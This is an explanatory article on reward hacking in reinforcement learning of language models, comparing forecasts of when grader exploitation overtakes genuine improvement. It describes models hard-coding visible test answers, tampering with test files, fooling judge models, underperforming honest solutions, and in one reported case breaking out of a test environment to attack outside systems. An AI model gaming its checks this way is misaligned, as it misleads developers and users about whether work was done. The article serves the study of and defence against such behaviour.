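# When grader exploitation overtakes genuine improvement in AI training: the competing forecasts

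## What the forecasts are about

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model responds to a task, something scores its responses, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use the method to teach language models mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the scoring. Its weakness is that the check that produces the score can be wrong. A model can therefore raise its score by getting better at the task or by finding responses that the check wrongly accepts. Forecasts differ on which of the two grows faster as training continues, partly because they use terms differently.

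### How a grader trains a model

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because mathematically it assigns probabilities to possible responses. In each round of training, the policy receives a task, such as a programming problem, and writes several responses. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) sampled between 16 and 64 per problem in its coding runs. A grader scores each response. The grader may be a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, another AI model acting as judge, or an automatic check such as a test suite. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys all three and finds each an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. The training algorithm then shifts the policy's probabilities slightly towards the responses that scored well. A training run repeats this round hundreds of times or more.

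Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the usual name for training against automatic checks. In the simplest case, the grader gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training then maximises the acceptance rate p, which is the share of all responses that the grader accepts, whether or not they do the task.

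Suppose a training task asks for a program that returns the largest prime factor of a number, with three visible tests: 15 should give 5, 28 should give 7, and 97 should give 97. A correct program factorises its input. Another program stores the three expected answers, returns the one that matches the input, and fails on almost any other number. Both programs pass every visible test and earn the same reward. The lookup program is an exploit, a response that the grader accepts although it does not do the intended task.

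Held-out tests, which check the same task but which the model never sees, usually expose a program that exploits its grader. *X-Coder* (2026), a study of training for competitive programming, reports a manual inspection of 700 programs from the trained model. The inspection found 60 with a hacking pattern, 56 of which contained memorised sample answers, and 59 of the 60 failed every hidden test. A program that exploits one grader can therefore simply fail under a stricter one.

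In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that an honest program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of a bug. They therefore count as exploits only programs that copy test values or return fixed answers, and they divide by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests. Dividing by all solutions would give a model too weak to pass any tests a hacking rate of zero. Moya and colleagues use the same denominator but count every accepted wrong response as an exploit, whether it comes from a bug or a trick. Every accepted response is then either correct or an exploit, which simplifies the arithmetic. The hacked share, q, is the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits.

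### What counts as reward hacking

Developers use the term "reward hacking" loosely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies it to any case in which a model fools its training process and collects reward without completing the task. By that definition, a single lookup program is reward hacking, even if the model is improving quickly.

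*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition, which is more demanding. It compares the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with the proxy reward, which the model receives in training. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally, no such reversal is possible, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen.

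That second proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may also choose at random, in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Almost no practical grader could meet that condition. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call it too restrictive and say instead that hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy drives the true reward below some threshold.

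Knowing that a grader is hackable is of little use for a forecast. It guarantees that a route to worse work exists, but we still don't know whether or when training will take it. Moya and colleagues derive a version of Skalse's definition that is useful for a training run. Under this version, reward hacking in the strict sense happens when acceptance rises and correctness falls between an earlier and a later point in the same run.

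### Three meanings of "overtake"

Suppose the grader accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Correct responses then make up p × (1 − q) of all the model's responses, and exploits make up p × q. The table shows a starting model and three possible results of training it. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Acceptance rate p | Hacked share q | Correct responses | Exploits |
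|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.10 | 54% | 6% |
| Hacked share grows, correctness still rises | 0.70 | 0.15 | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| Reward rises, correctness falls | 0.64 | 0.20 | 51.2% | 12.8% |
| Exploits outnumber correct responses | 0.80 | 0.55 | 36% | 44% |

Suppose the share of responses that pass the grader (p) rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and the hacked share of those passes (q) rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Exploits then grow by three quarters, from 6% to 10.5% of all responses, while correct responses grow by about a tenth, from 54% to 59.5%. A growing hacked share means that exploits are growing faster in proportion than correct responses. But the model also does the task correctly more often than before, so someone who cares about the finished product might be content to continue training.

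If p rises only to 0.64 while q doubles to 0.20, reward still increases, but the share of correct responses falls from 54% to 51.2%. This is reward hacking in the strict sense. At that value of p, the model would still have improved if the hacked share, q, had stayed below about 0.16.

Exploits form the majority of accepted responses only when q passes 0.5, which may happen much later or never. A majority of exploits also doesn't imply that the model has become worse. For example, a weak model might start with p at 0.10 and q at 0.30, so that 7% of its responses are correct. If p and q both rise to 0.60, most of its reward comes from exploits, but the share of correct responses has risen to 24%.

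These distinctions show up in real runs. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model of 14 billion parameters on contest problems. The reward came from a test suite with deliberate holes, and a complete suite that played no part in the reward measured true success. The pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later collapsed to 0.12, while the pass rate on the flawed suite climbed to 0.86. Sustained hacking began only near step 164, by their definition the point at which a quarter of responses, in two evaluations running, passed the flawed suite and almost wholly failed the complete one. At step 180 the figure was about 0.40, so hacks became a majority of all responses later still, on the way to a ceiling near 0.65. Asked when exploitation overtook honest work here, one person could answer step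 100 and another some step after 180. (Part of the gap comes from programs that passed the training tests and only some of the complete ones, a class that the study keeps apart from outright hacks.)

Whether exploits are in the majority depends on which responses are counted. Deng and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which at least half of all sampled responses, including rejected ones, hack. The last row of the table falls short of that threshold because exploits make up 55% of accepted responses but only 44% of all responses. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead look for the step at which a gap between the flawed reward and a clean one appears together with visible shortcut behaviour.

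The reward curve does not reveal any of these dates. Moya and colleagues gave a small language model a digit-replacement task with a grader that checked only the last two digits, and put a misleading hint in each prompt. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of responses were correct. The experimenters deliberately designed the task to be exploitable and included exploits among the examples the model first learned from, so the result does not estimate how common such collapses are. It does show that a grader can accept nearly every response from a model that is almost always wrong. Moya and colleagues also prove that, without further information about correctness, the training record cannot in general distinguish a run full of exploits from a clean one. An audit provides that information by checking accepted responses with a more reliable method.

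### One run, or one model after another

The forecasts also differ in how they measure time. Deng and colleagues count training steps within a single run, with the grader held fixed. Other people who say that exploitation is gaining ground mean calendar time, and compare this year's models with last year's. From one year to the next, developers change the tasks, repair the graders and start again from a different model.

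Comparisons between finished models can reveal little about how exploitation changes during training. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to make this measurement unreliable. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. These tests of finished models don't show whether exploits grew faster than honest solutions at any step of the training that produced GPT-5.6 Sol. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can also change the cheating rate.

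Anthropic's account of its own training also concerns successive generations, but it compares different quantities. The company writes that by spring 2026, reward hacks and misconfigured tasks had begun to outpace its ability to filter or fix them. The post gives no figures for the hacked share or for correctness. In principle, the hacked share could have been low and correctness high in most runs while the backlog grew.

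Two forecasters can seem to contradict each other while agreeing on every fact, and both may be right. One says that exploits always win, meaning that any run against a fixed grader ends badly if it goes on long enough. The other says that exploits never win, meaning that developers stop in time, fix the grader, and start the next generation with a lower hacked share than the last.

### The three forecasts and why the date matters

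There are three competing forecasts. The first is that exploitation already exceeds genuine improvement in the training of coding models. The second puts this crossover in the future, when models can produce work whose faults the grader can no longer find. The third is that the crossover never happens, provided that checking improves as fast as the models do. Few people have stated any of these forecasts outright, and they are mostly implied by arguments or experimental results. They differ on how the grader's error changes as models become more capable and on how soon honest gains run out. The second matters because a model that has solved every task within its reach can gain further reward only through exploits. A forecaster who expects graders to close loopholes as fast as models find them can accept that honest gains will end and still expect no crossover. But one who expects the grader's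 error to grow will expect a crossover even if plenty of honest progress remains.

Published opinion on the first assumption leans towards pessimism. Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. Deng and colleagues argue that closing loopholes in advance gets harder, and in September 2026 Anthropic said much the same about its own training. But this doesn't mean that prevention will fail, since the effort and tools that go into checking may grow as well.

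Developers have practical reasons to want to know when exploitation will overtake genuine improvement. Fixing the grader after a model has learned to exploit it seems to suppress the behaviour without removing the tendency. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was already hacking to the complete test suite, the hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps. They restored the flawed suite after 80 steps, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Developers can avoid this relapse by acting before the behaviour takes hold, but doing so disrupts development. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model to resume from a point before the model had learned to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its production training environments for roughly a month.

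The damage may also spread beyond the training tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments for the problems with their agents that summer. To test the connection, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to get a higher score, which Anthropic's production models did far less.

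## How exploits gain on honest solutions within a training run

All three forecasts depend on how training changes the mix of accepted responses through many small updates. In their mathematical analysis, Moya and colleagues divide a model's responses into correct responses, exploits and rejected responses, and write pG for the probability of a correct response and pH for that of an exploit. The reward depends only on the sum of the two, the acceptance rate p, so it does not favour correct responses over exploits. Which of them gains depends on how the model learns from accepted responses.

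The analysis replaces the separate steps of real training with gradient flow, a smooth path along which the model's parameters always move in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Average reward therefore can't fall during training, even if correctness declines.

### When correctness falls while reward rises

The probability of a correct response, pG = p × (1 − q), where q is the hacked share, changes at the rate

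dpG/dt = (1 − q)·(dp/dt) − p·(dq/dt)

The term (1 − q)·(dp/dt) is the correctness that the model gains because the grader accepts more of its responses. The term p·(dq/dt) is the correctness that it loses because exploits make up more of what the grader accepts. Correctness falls when the loss is larger than the gain:

p·(dq/dt) > (1 − q)·(dp/dt)

The more a model already hacks, the smaller the further increase in hacking needed to make it worse at the task. Suppose the grader accepts 60% of a model's responses (p = 0.60) and 10% of those are hacks (q = 0.10). If acceptance rises by one percentage point and the hacked share stays the same, correct responses rise by 0.9 points. The hacked share would have to rise by 1.5 points to cancel that gain. If q were already 0.50, a rise of just over 0.8 points would be enough to cancel the gain from the same increase in acceptance.

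Moya and colleagues prove that a run contains reward hacking in the strict sense if and only if this inequality holds at some moment. A run would still qualify if correctness dipped briefly and then recovered. A forecast that strict reward hacking will occur somewhere in a run is therefore little evidence of how the run ends.

### What makes the hacked share grow

A growing hacked share is an easier condition to meet, because correctness may still be rising. For each group of responses, there is a direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the group's probability fastest. Call these directions sG for correct responses, sH for exploits and sN for rejected responses. Moya and colleagues show that the hacked share grows when

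(sH − sG)·(sG − sN) + q·|sH − sG|² > 0

The quantity q·|sH − sG|² is called the hack bias. Exploits make up a fraction q of the accepted responses, so they supply the same fraction of the push that those responses give the model. The hack bias is never negative, and it gets stronger as the hacked share grows. This can create a feedback loop, but does not guarantee one, because the three directions also change during training.

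The other term, (sH − sG)·(sG − sN), is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct ones. For example, learning to read the visible tests more closely helps a coding model write honest programs, but it may help even more with writing programs that store the expected answers in a lookup table. Leakage can also be negative. Learning to factorise numbers, for example, could make honest programs more likely and both failed programs and lookup tables less likely. If negative leakage outweighs the hack bias, the hacked share shrinks.

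Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a small simulation, in which a model chose responses from a fixed list. Each response had four numerical features, and the model learned how much weight to give each one. On one feature, exploits averaged +1 and correct responses averaged −1. They varied where the rejected responses lay. At the start, the grader accepted two thirds of responses, and 30% of those accepted were exploits.

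With the rejected responses at −1.5, the move from rejected to correct responses also led towards the exploits, and correctness rose briefly before declining. With the rejected responses at −0.5, correctness improved for longer before it fell, and at +0.5 it rose throughout. In this simulation, the hack bias starts at 4q, where q is the starting hacked share, and the leakage starts at +1, −1 and −3 in the three cases. According to the formula, exploits therefore gain when q is above zero at −1.5, above 25% at −0.5 and above 75% at +0.5. Two graders that make the same mistakes equally often can thus have opposite effects, depending on what the failed attempts look like.

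A second comparison held the rejected responses at −0.5 and varied the starting hacked share. When that share was 10%, correctness rose throughout the recorded period. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. A small neural network that learned its own features behaved the same way. Exploits can therefore gain while still a minority.

### The commoner response gains

The simplest case has one task and three possible responses: one correct (G), one exploit (H) and one rejected. Each response has an adjustable number θ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The log-odds of exploit against correct, z = ln(pH/pG), therefore equals θH − θG.

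A small increase in θG raises pG at the rate pG(1 − pG) and lowers pH at the rate pG·pH. The acceptance rate p therefore rises at the rate pG(1 − p). By the same reasoning, an increase in θH raises it at the rate pH(1 − p). Gradient flow changes each logit at exactly these rates, and subtracting one from the other gives

dz/dt = (1 − p)(pH − pG)

The more common kind of accepted response, exploit or honest solution, gains on the other. Both earn the same reward each time, but the more common kind earns it more often and so is reinforced more. In the general condition, leakage here equals −1 and hack bias equals 2q, so exploits gain only if they already make up more than half of the accepted responses. Moya and colleagues caution that this result comes from giving each response its own logit, and that some neural networks may not follow it.

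Similar behaviour appears when every accepted response is correct. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) studied GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, using a model with three equally good answers. Even when all three started equally likely, random differences in sampling gave one an early lead, and training concentrated on it. When one answer started out more likely, this happened faster and more predictably. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, with small enough steps and no penalty for departing from the starting model, a model trained with GRPO eventually puts all its probability on a single response. If one of the equally rewarded answers is an exploit, GRPO treats it the same as the others.

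*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about training with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting probabilities. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a given prompt by the same factor. It therefore filters out rejected responses but does not change the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Real training takes gradient steps, often with little or no penalty, so that share can rise or fall.

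### An easy task and a hard one

The more common response gains during training, so the same exploit can die out on one task and take over on another. In a made-up example, a model produces exploits 1% of the time on each of two tasks. It gives a correct response 50% of the time on the easy task but only 0.1% of the time on the hard one. For now, the example assumes that training on one task has no effect on the other.

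On the easy task, the log-odds of exploit against correct change at the rate (1 − 0.51) × (0.01 − 0.50), or about −0.24. Exploits lose ground quickly. On the hard task, the rate is (1 − 0.011) × (0.01 − 0.001), or about +0.009. Exploits gain there, slowly at first, because the model rarely earns any reward at all. The table follows the softmax equations until the grader accepts 99% of responses on each task. (The quantity e^(−θG) − e^(−θH) stays constant along the way, which fixes the end point.)

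| | Correct | Exploits | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, start | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Easy task, 99% accepted | 98.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Hard task, start | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| Hard task, 99% accepted | 0.1% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Both tasks together, start | 25% | 1% | 4% |
| Both tasks together, 99% accepted | 49.5% | 49.5% | 50% |

On the hard task, the share of correct responses rises to about 0.6% as training eliminates rejected responses, then falls as exploits replace correct ones. Across both tasks, the correct share nearly doubles while the hacked share rises from 4% to about half.

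Most of the rise in the combined hacked share comes from the hard task supplying more of the accepted responses, not from exploits beating correct responses on either task. Li and colleagues point out that a hacked share pooled across prompts can grow even if the mix of hacked and correct responses stays the same on every prompt, provided that the prompts with the most exploits also have the most room for acceptance to grow. If the hacked share in the example had stayed at 2% on the easy task and 91% on the hard one, raising acceptance to 99% on both would still have lifted the combined figure from 4% to 46%. A forecaster who sees only the combined figure cannot tell whether the model is hacking more on each task or has started to earn reward on tasks where it was already hacking.

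If the model writes 16 responses per round on the hard task, at least one is an exploit in about 15% of rounds, and at least one is correct in fewer than 2%. The model's first reward on that task will therefore probably be for an exploit.

### How exploits spread from hard tasks to easy ones

A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update on one task also changes its behaviour on others. Li and colleagues separate this effect from what the model learns on the task itself. When a wrong response relies on the same parameters across prompts, accepting it on one prompt raises its probability on the others, and rejecting it lowers that probability. The size of the change depends on how often the model produces the response on the prompt being graded. Training on other tasks therefore suppresses an exploit that works on only one task, but not one that works on all of them.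 Correct responses benefit less from this effect because the right answer to one question is usually wrong for the next.

In the two-task example, the easy task at first resists exploits strongly. But by the time exploits reach half of all responses on the hard task, the softmax equations put acceptance on the easy task at about 99%. Few rejected responses remain for the model to learn from, and the log-odds there now move against the exploit at a rate of only about 0.01. Meanwhile the exploit's logit on the hard task is rising at about 0.25. If the exploit works on both tasks and just 5% of that rise carries over, exploits start to gain on the easy task too, even though the model already solves it almost every time. (This assumes that correct answers to the two tasks have nothing in common.)

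Li and colleagues tested the effect of sharing a wrong answer across questions, using 64 single-digit multiplication questions. Their network had about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. For each question, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many questions accepted the same wrong answer while keeping the number of grader errors constant.

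The hacked share, averaged over questions, started near 13%. When each wrong answer worked on only one question, training cut it to 2.5%. When one wrong answer worked on all 64, it ended at 16% on average, although the ten runs varied widely and half finished below 13%. The result was clearer with GRPO, where the hacked share fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one question and rose by 66 points when one worked on all 64. When each question had its own copy of the network, so that learning on one question could not affect another, the number of questions that shared a wrong answer made almost no difference.

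Larger training steps also helped exploits. With the standard optimiser at its two highest learning rates, even wrong answers that worked on only one question gained. Using a KL penalty as a defence had drawbacks too. Where sharing would have suppressed exploits, a strong penalty preserved them and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%.

The number of errors in a grader is a poor guide to the danger. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. The first removed a wrong answer that the grader accepted on every question, and the second removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one question each. Starting from the same model, the first repair left accuracy 8 percentage points higher than the second did at one learning rate, and 38 points higher at a faster one. The grader's reward stayed at 0.973 or above in every case, so a developer could not have detected the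 problem from the reward curve.

The experiment differs greatly from training a coding model. The network was tiny, the experimenters had planted the wrong answers during earlier training, and a shared error was the same two digits each time. In a language model, the shared element could instead be a habit, such as writing programs that look up answers copied from the visible tests. Each program would be different, but the habit would work wherever the tests were visible.

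### From theory to language models

The growth conditions hold exactly only under assumptions that real training breaks. Moya and colleagues keep the grader and the mix of tasks fixed, while developers add tests and change tasks during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a fixed grader's error rate can rise over time, because a model can learn to trigger the grader's systematic errors. The paper found that training could collapse when such errors were easy to trigger and conflicted with the real task.

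Moya and colleagues also assume that the grader never rejects a correct response. If it sometimes does, overall correctness can fall even while exploits become rarer, because rejected correct responses may disappear faster than accepted correct ones appear. Finally, the theory uses exact gradients, while real training estimates them from samples and takes finite steps. In the simulation, small enough steps followed the theoretical path closely.

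Moya and colleagues tested whether the predictions hold under sampling by using the digit-replacement task on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on a mixture of correct solutions, exploits and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. They ran the GRPO training five times from each of two starting models, N40 and N20, which are named for the percentage of rejected answers in their fine-tuning mixtures.

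| | N40 before | N40 after | N20 before | N20 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 69.5% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 98.8% |
| Correct responses | 30.5% | 2.2% | 31.2% | 0.5% |
| Hacked share | 56.2% | 97.8% | 61.2% | 99.5% |

The collapse took only 320 sampled responses per run, and audit-based corrections to the same training prevented it. The experiment shows that strict reward hacking does not depend on exact gradients. It doesn't show a rare exploit taking over, because exploits already outnumbered correct responses in both starting models. The more common type became dominant, as the softmax case predicts.

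*Countdown-Code* comes closer to that. Its task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can earn reward by tampering instead of solving the puzzle. The paper counts a response as a hack when it passes the test without solving the original puzzle.

The experimenters first trained eight open models with reinforcement learning alone. Two learned to hack and the other six got better at the game. The experimenters then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to hack on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that were hacks o4-mini produced unprompted. Hacking was still close to zero after fine-tuning, but once reinforcement learning began, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct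 and Qwen3-8B rose to 80–90% during training and above 96% in the final evaluation.

The effect varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked after the same treatment, and the hacking rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. In a separate test, the experimenters fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Models were slowest to start hacking when 5% of the examples were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three levels, while the two Qwen models levelled off at lower rates with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%. To check that the hacks were responsible, the experimenters removed them from the original data and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, its best result under any of the conditions they compared.

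Even if training favors the more common response, an exploit this rare can still win, probably in part because 1.2% is an average across puzzles. The experimenters noticed that o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, so the hacks in its data probably came mostly from hard puzzles. A model that imitates them could hack very rarely overall but, on the hardest puzzles, hack more often than it finds an honest solution.

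Disabling the test also works on every puzzle, and sharing helped exploits under the same condition in the multiplication experiment. Li and colleagues suggest this is one reason reinforcement learning amplified hacking in *Countdown-Code*. They contrast *Countdown-Code* with Chuyifei Zhang's study of coding tests whose gaps differ from task to task, where training did not increase rewarded errors on individual tasks. They have not tested this explanation on either set of models.

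The models also hacked tests outside the game. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, another AI model judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. The share of hacks among these solutions rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models had learned to tamper with a test in the game but hard-coded answers on HumanEval, so their hacking generalized beyond the specific method they had learned.

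In the original game, the rate of honest solutions levelled off when hacking began in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the two models that learned to hack without prior examples. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the rate fell as hacking became more common, with the models abandoning solutions they had previously been able to find.

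## What happens when honest gains run out

Even if exploits become no easier to find, a forecast of a crossover can be based on saturation, the point at which honest work can earn little more reward. But saturation can occur either because the model has solved the task or because the task is beyond its ability, and the prospects for exploits are very different in the two cases.

### Solved tasks and tasks out of reach

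GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that response. When all the responses in a group pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

It is common for all of a model's attempts at a prompt to succeed, and also for all of them to fail. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the number of fully solved prompts keeps growing during training, so fewer prompts contribute to each update. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a study of visual Sudoku puzzles, 99.7% of the groups of attempts on the hardest puzzles gave DAPO's method nothing to learn from, because every attempt had failed.

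Whether a task is out of reach depends on the model and on how often it tries. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) calls a problem unsolvable if a model fails it 64 times out of 64. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did so on 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems. Some of these problems may only be very hard, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would also fail 64 times in a row about half the time. Other tasks stay out of reach however capable the model becomes, because their tests are wrong. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) induces reward hacking with 103 coding problems whose tests are deliberately incorrect, so that a correct program fails them and an exploit can pass. The misconfigured tasks that Anthropic reported in its own training could have the same effect by accident.

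Honest gains can also run out while reward is still climbing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same problems 20 times. After the fifth pass, its success rate on those problems rose from 69% to 77%, but its accuracy on other problems stayed near 72%. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought the honest gains lasted longer than they did.

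### A hidden reward for one word

The experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) varied how much honest progress was left and measured how fast a model took up an unrelated reward. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model of one billion parameters, for 100 steps at a time. The visible task was to write a short text under explicit rules. A text about the benefits of exercise, for example, had to have exactly five sentences, all in lowercase and without commas, and to satisfy six further rules that a program could check. The model also earned a hidden reward whenever its text contained an arbitrary word, such as "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The total was a weighted average:

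reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

Here w is the weight of the hidden reward. Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same and changed only how the rules counted towards the visible score.

| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must hold | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
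| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word, "silver", spread fastest when the visible task was nearly impossible and slowest when the model could still improve at it. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition. If every text in a group has the same visible score, the hidden word alone determines which texts score above average. If the visible scores differ, a text that contains "silver" but breaks several rules may still score below average, and training then makes that text less likely.

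In a further test, the company added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v". Using "silver" now lowered the visible reward, yet the model started using the word more readily. The company's explanation is that the rule made the visible reward harder to raise, so the hidden reward was easier to gain.

The ranking rests on thin evidence. Prime Intellect mentions no repeat runs, and the two improvable versions of the task differ by 19 steps, more than the 7 to 11 steps that separate the saturated versions from the faster of them. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as difficulty did. When a system message told the model not to write about metals, the word took off at step 41 instead of step 64. The company also runs a hosted training service, and its post launches a programme that gives away free runs for experiments of this kind, so it had a commercial interest in showing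 that they are cheap and productive. (It puts the cost of one demonstration at $0.64.)

### Why a solved task need not favour exploits

A text that contains "silver" gets a bonus but can still follow every rule, so it is not necessarily an exploit. The bonus matters for the saturation assumption because Prime Intellect added it on top of the visible score, and it still added reward after the model had solved the visible task. A pass-or-fail grader gives no such bonus, so an exploit on a solved task gets no more reward than an honest solution.

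Suppose a model writes 16 responses and one differs from the rest. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, so the table gives the differing response's advantage before and after that division. The hidden weight of 0.1 is invented.

| | Reward of the other 15 | Reward of the odd one | Advantage before dividing | Advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
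| Solved task, pass-or-fail grader, one exploit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved task, hidden bonus, one text with the word | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 3.9 |
| Unreachable task, pass-or-fail grader, one exploit | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 3.9 |

Under a pass-or-fail grader, training makes the exploit on the solved task neither more nor less likely. The softmax equation gives the same result, because the rate at which exploits become more or less common shrinks to zero as the acceptance rate p approaches 1. With a bonus, however small, dividing by the standard deviation makes the solved task equivalent to an unreachable one.

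When a model already solves its tasks honestly, training therefore favours exploits only where they score higher or take less effort. A grader that adds points for style or detail can score an exploit higher, and one that deducts points for length can favour a shortcut over a full solution. On tasks the model can't solve honestly, an exploit needs no such advantage because it competes only with failures. The more rarely the grader accepts a response, the harder training pushes towards each accepted one. According to *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the push is proportional to √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of responses accepted.

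Many exploits work only some of the time, and training tends to discourage these on nearly solved tasks. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) point out in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a pattern becomes more common on average only if the grader accepts it more often than it accepts the group of responses as a whole. An exploit that succeeds 60% of the time becomes less common on a task where 95% of responses pass, and more common on one where 5% do. Once the model stops producing rejected responses, training no longer discourages exploits on that task, which leaves it open to exploits learned on harder ones.

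### Difficulty under a pass-or-fail grader

Lyu and colleagues also ran the experiment that Prime Intellect's design leaves out, in which a judge's acceptance is the only reward. Their policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems, and the judge was another language model that compared each answer with a reference. They drew hard tasks from problems the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy tasks from those it had solved five to seven times. Before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy to produce 14 known kinds of answer that can fool such judges.

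They counted exploitation as starting once wrong but accepted answers of one kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. That happened in 12 of 21 runs on hard tasks and in none of the 12 on easy tasks. Some judges were used only on hard tasks, so the fairest comparison uses the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty. Exploitation started only on the hard tasks in seven of those pairs, and only on the easy tasks in none.

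The judges were no more lenient on hard problems, accepting 14.7% of the planted kinds of answer in both sets. But the judges that could be fooled accepted only about a fifth of all responses on hard tasks, compared with nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard task. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, which may explain part of the gap. Neither set was extreme, as the untrained policy solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. The result therefore supports a general effect of difficulty but doesn't test fully solved tasks, where the prediction still rests on the arithmetic above.

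Coding experiments suggest the same. In Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, every unmonitored run on the hardest mix of problems learned to hack. On the easiest mix, 60% of runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

Models that have finished training also exploit more when honest work gets harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 two versions of the same multi-step computer tasks. The harder version left the same shortcuts open but roughly doubled the number of actions an honest solution took. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 0–13.9% to 1.2–22.3%. Thaman counts a run as an exploit if the model took a forbidden shortcut, even if its final answer was right. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar rise across five levels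 of difficulty in three puzzle games, for most of the five models it tested. Because training was already over, these results show that difficulty makes a model more likely to use exploits it can already find, not that training on hard tasks creates the tendency to exploit.

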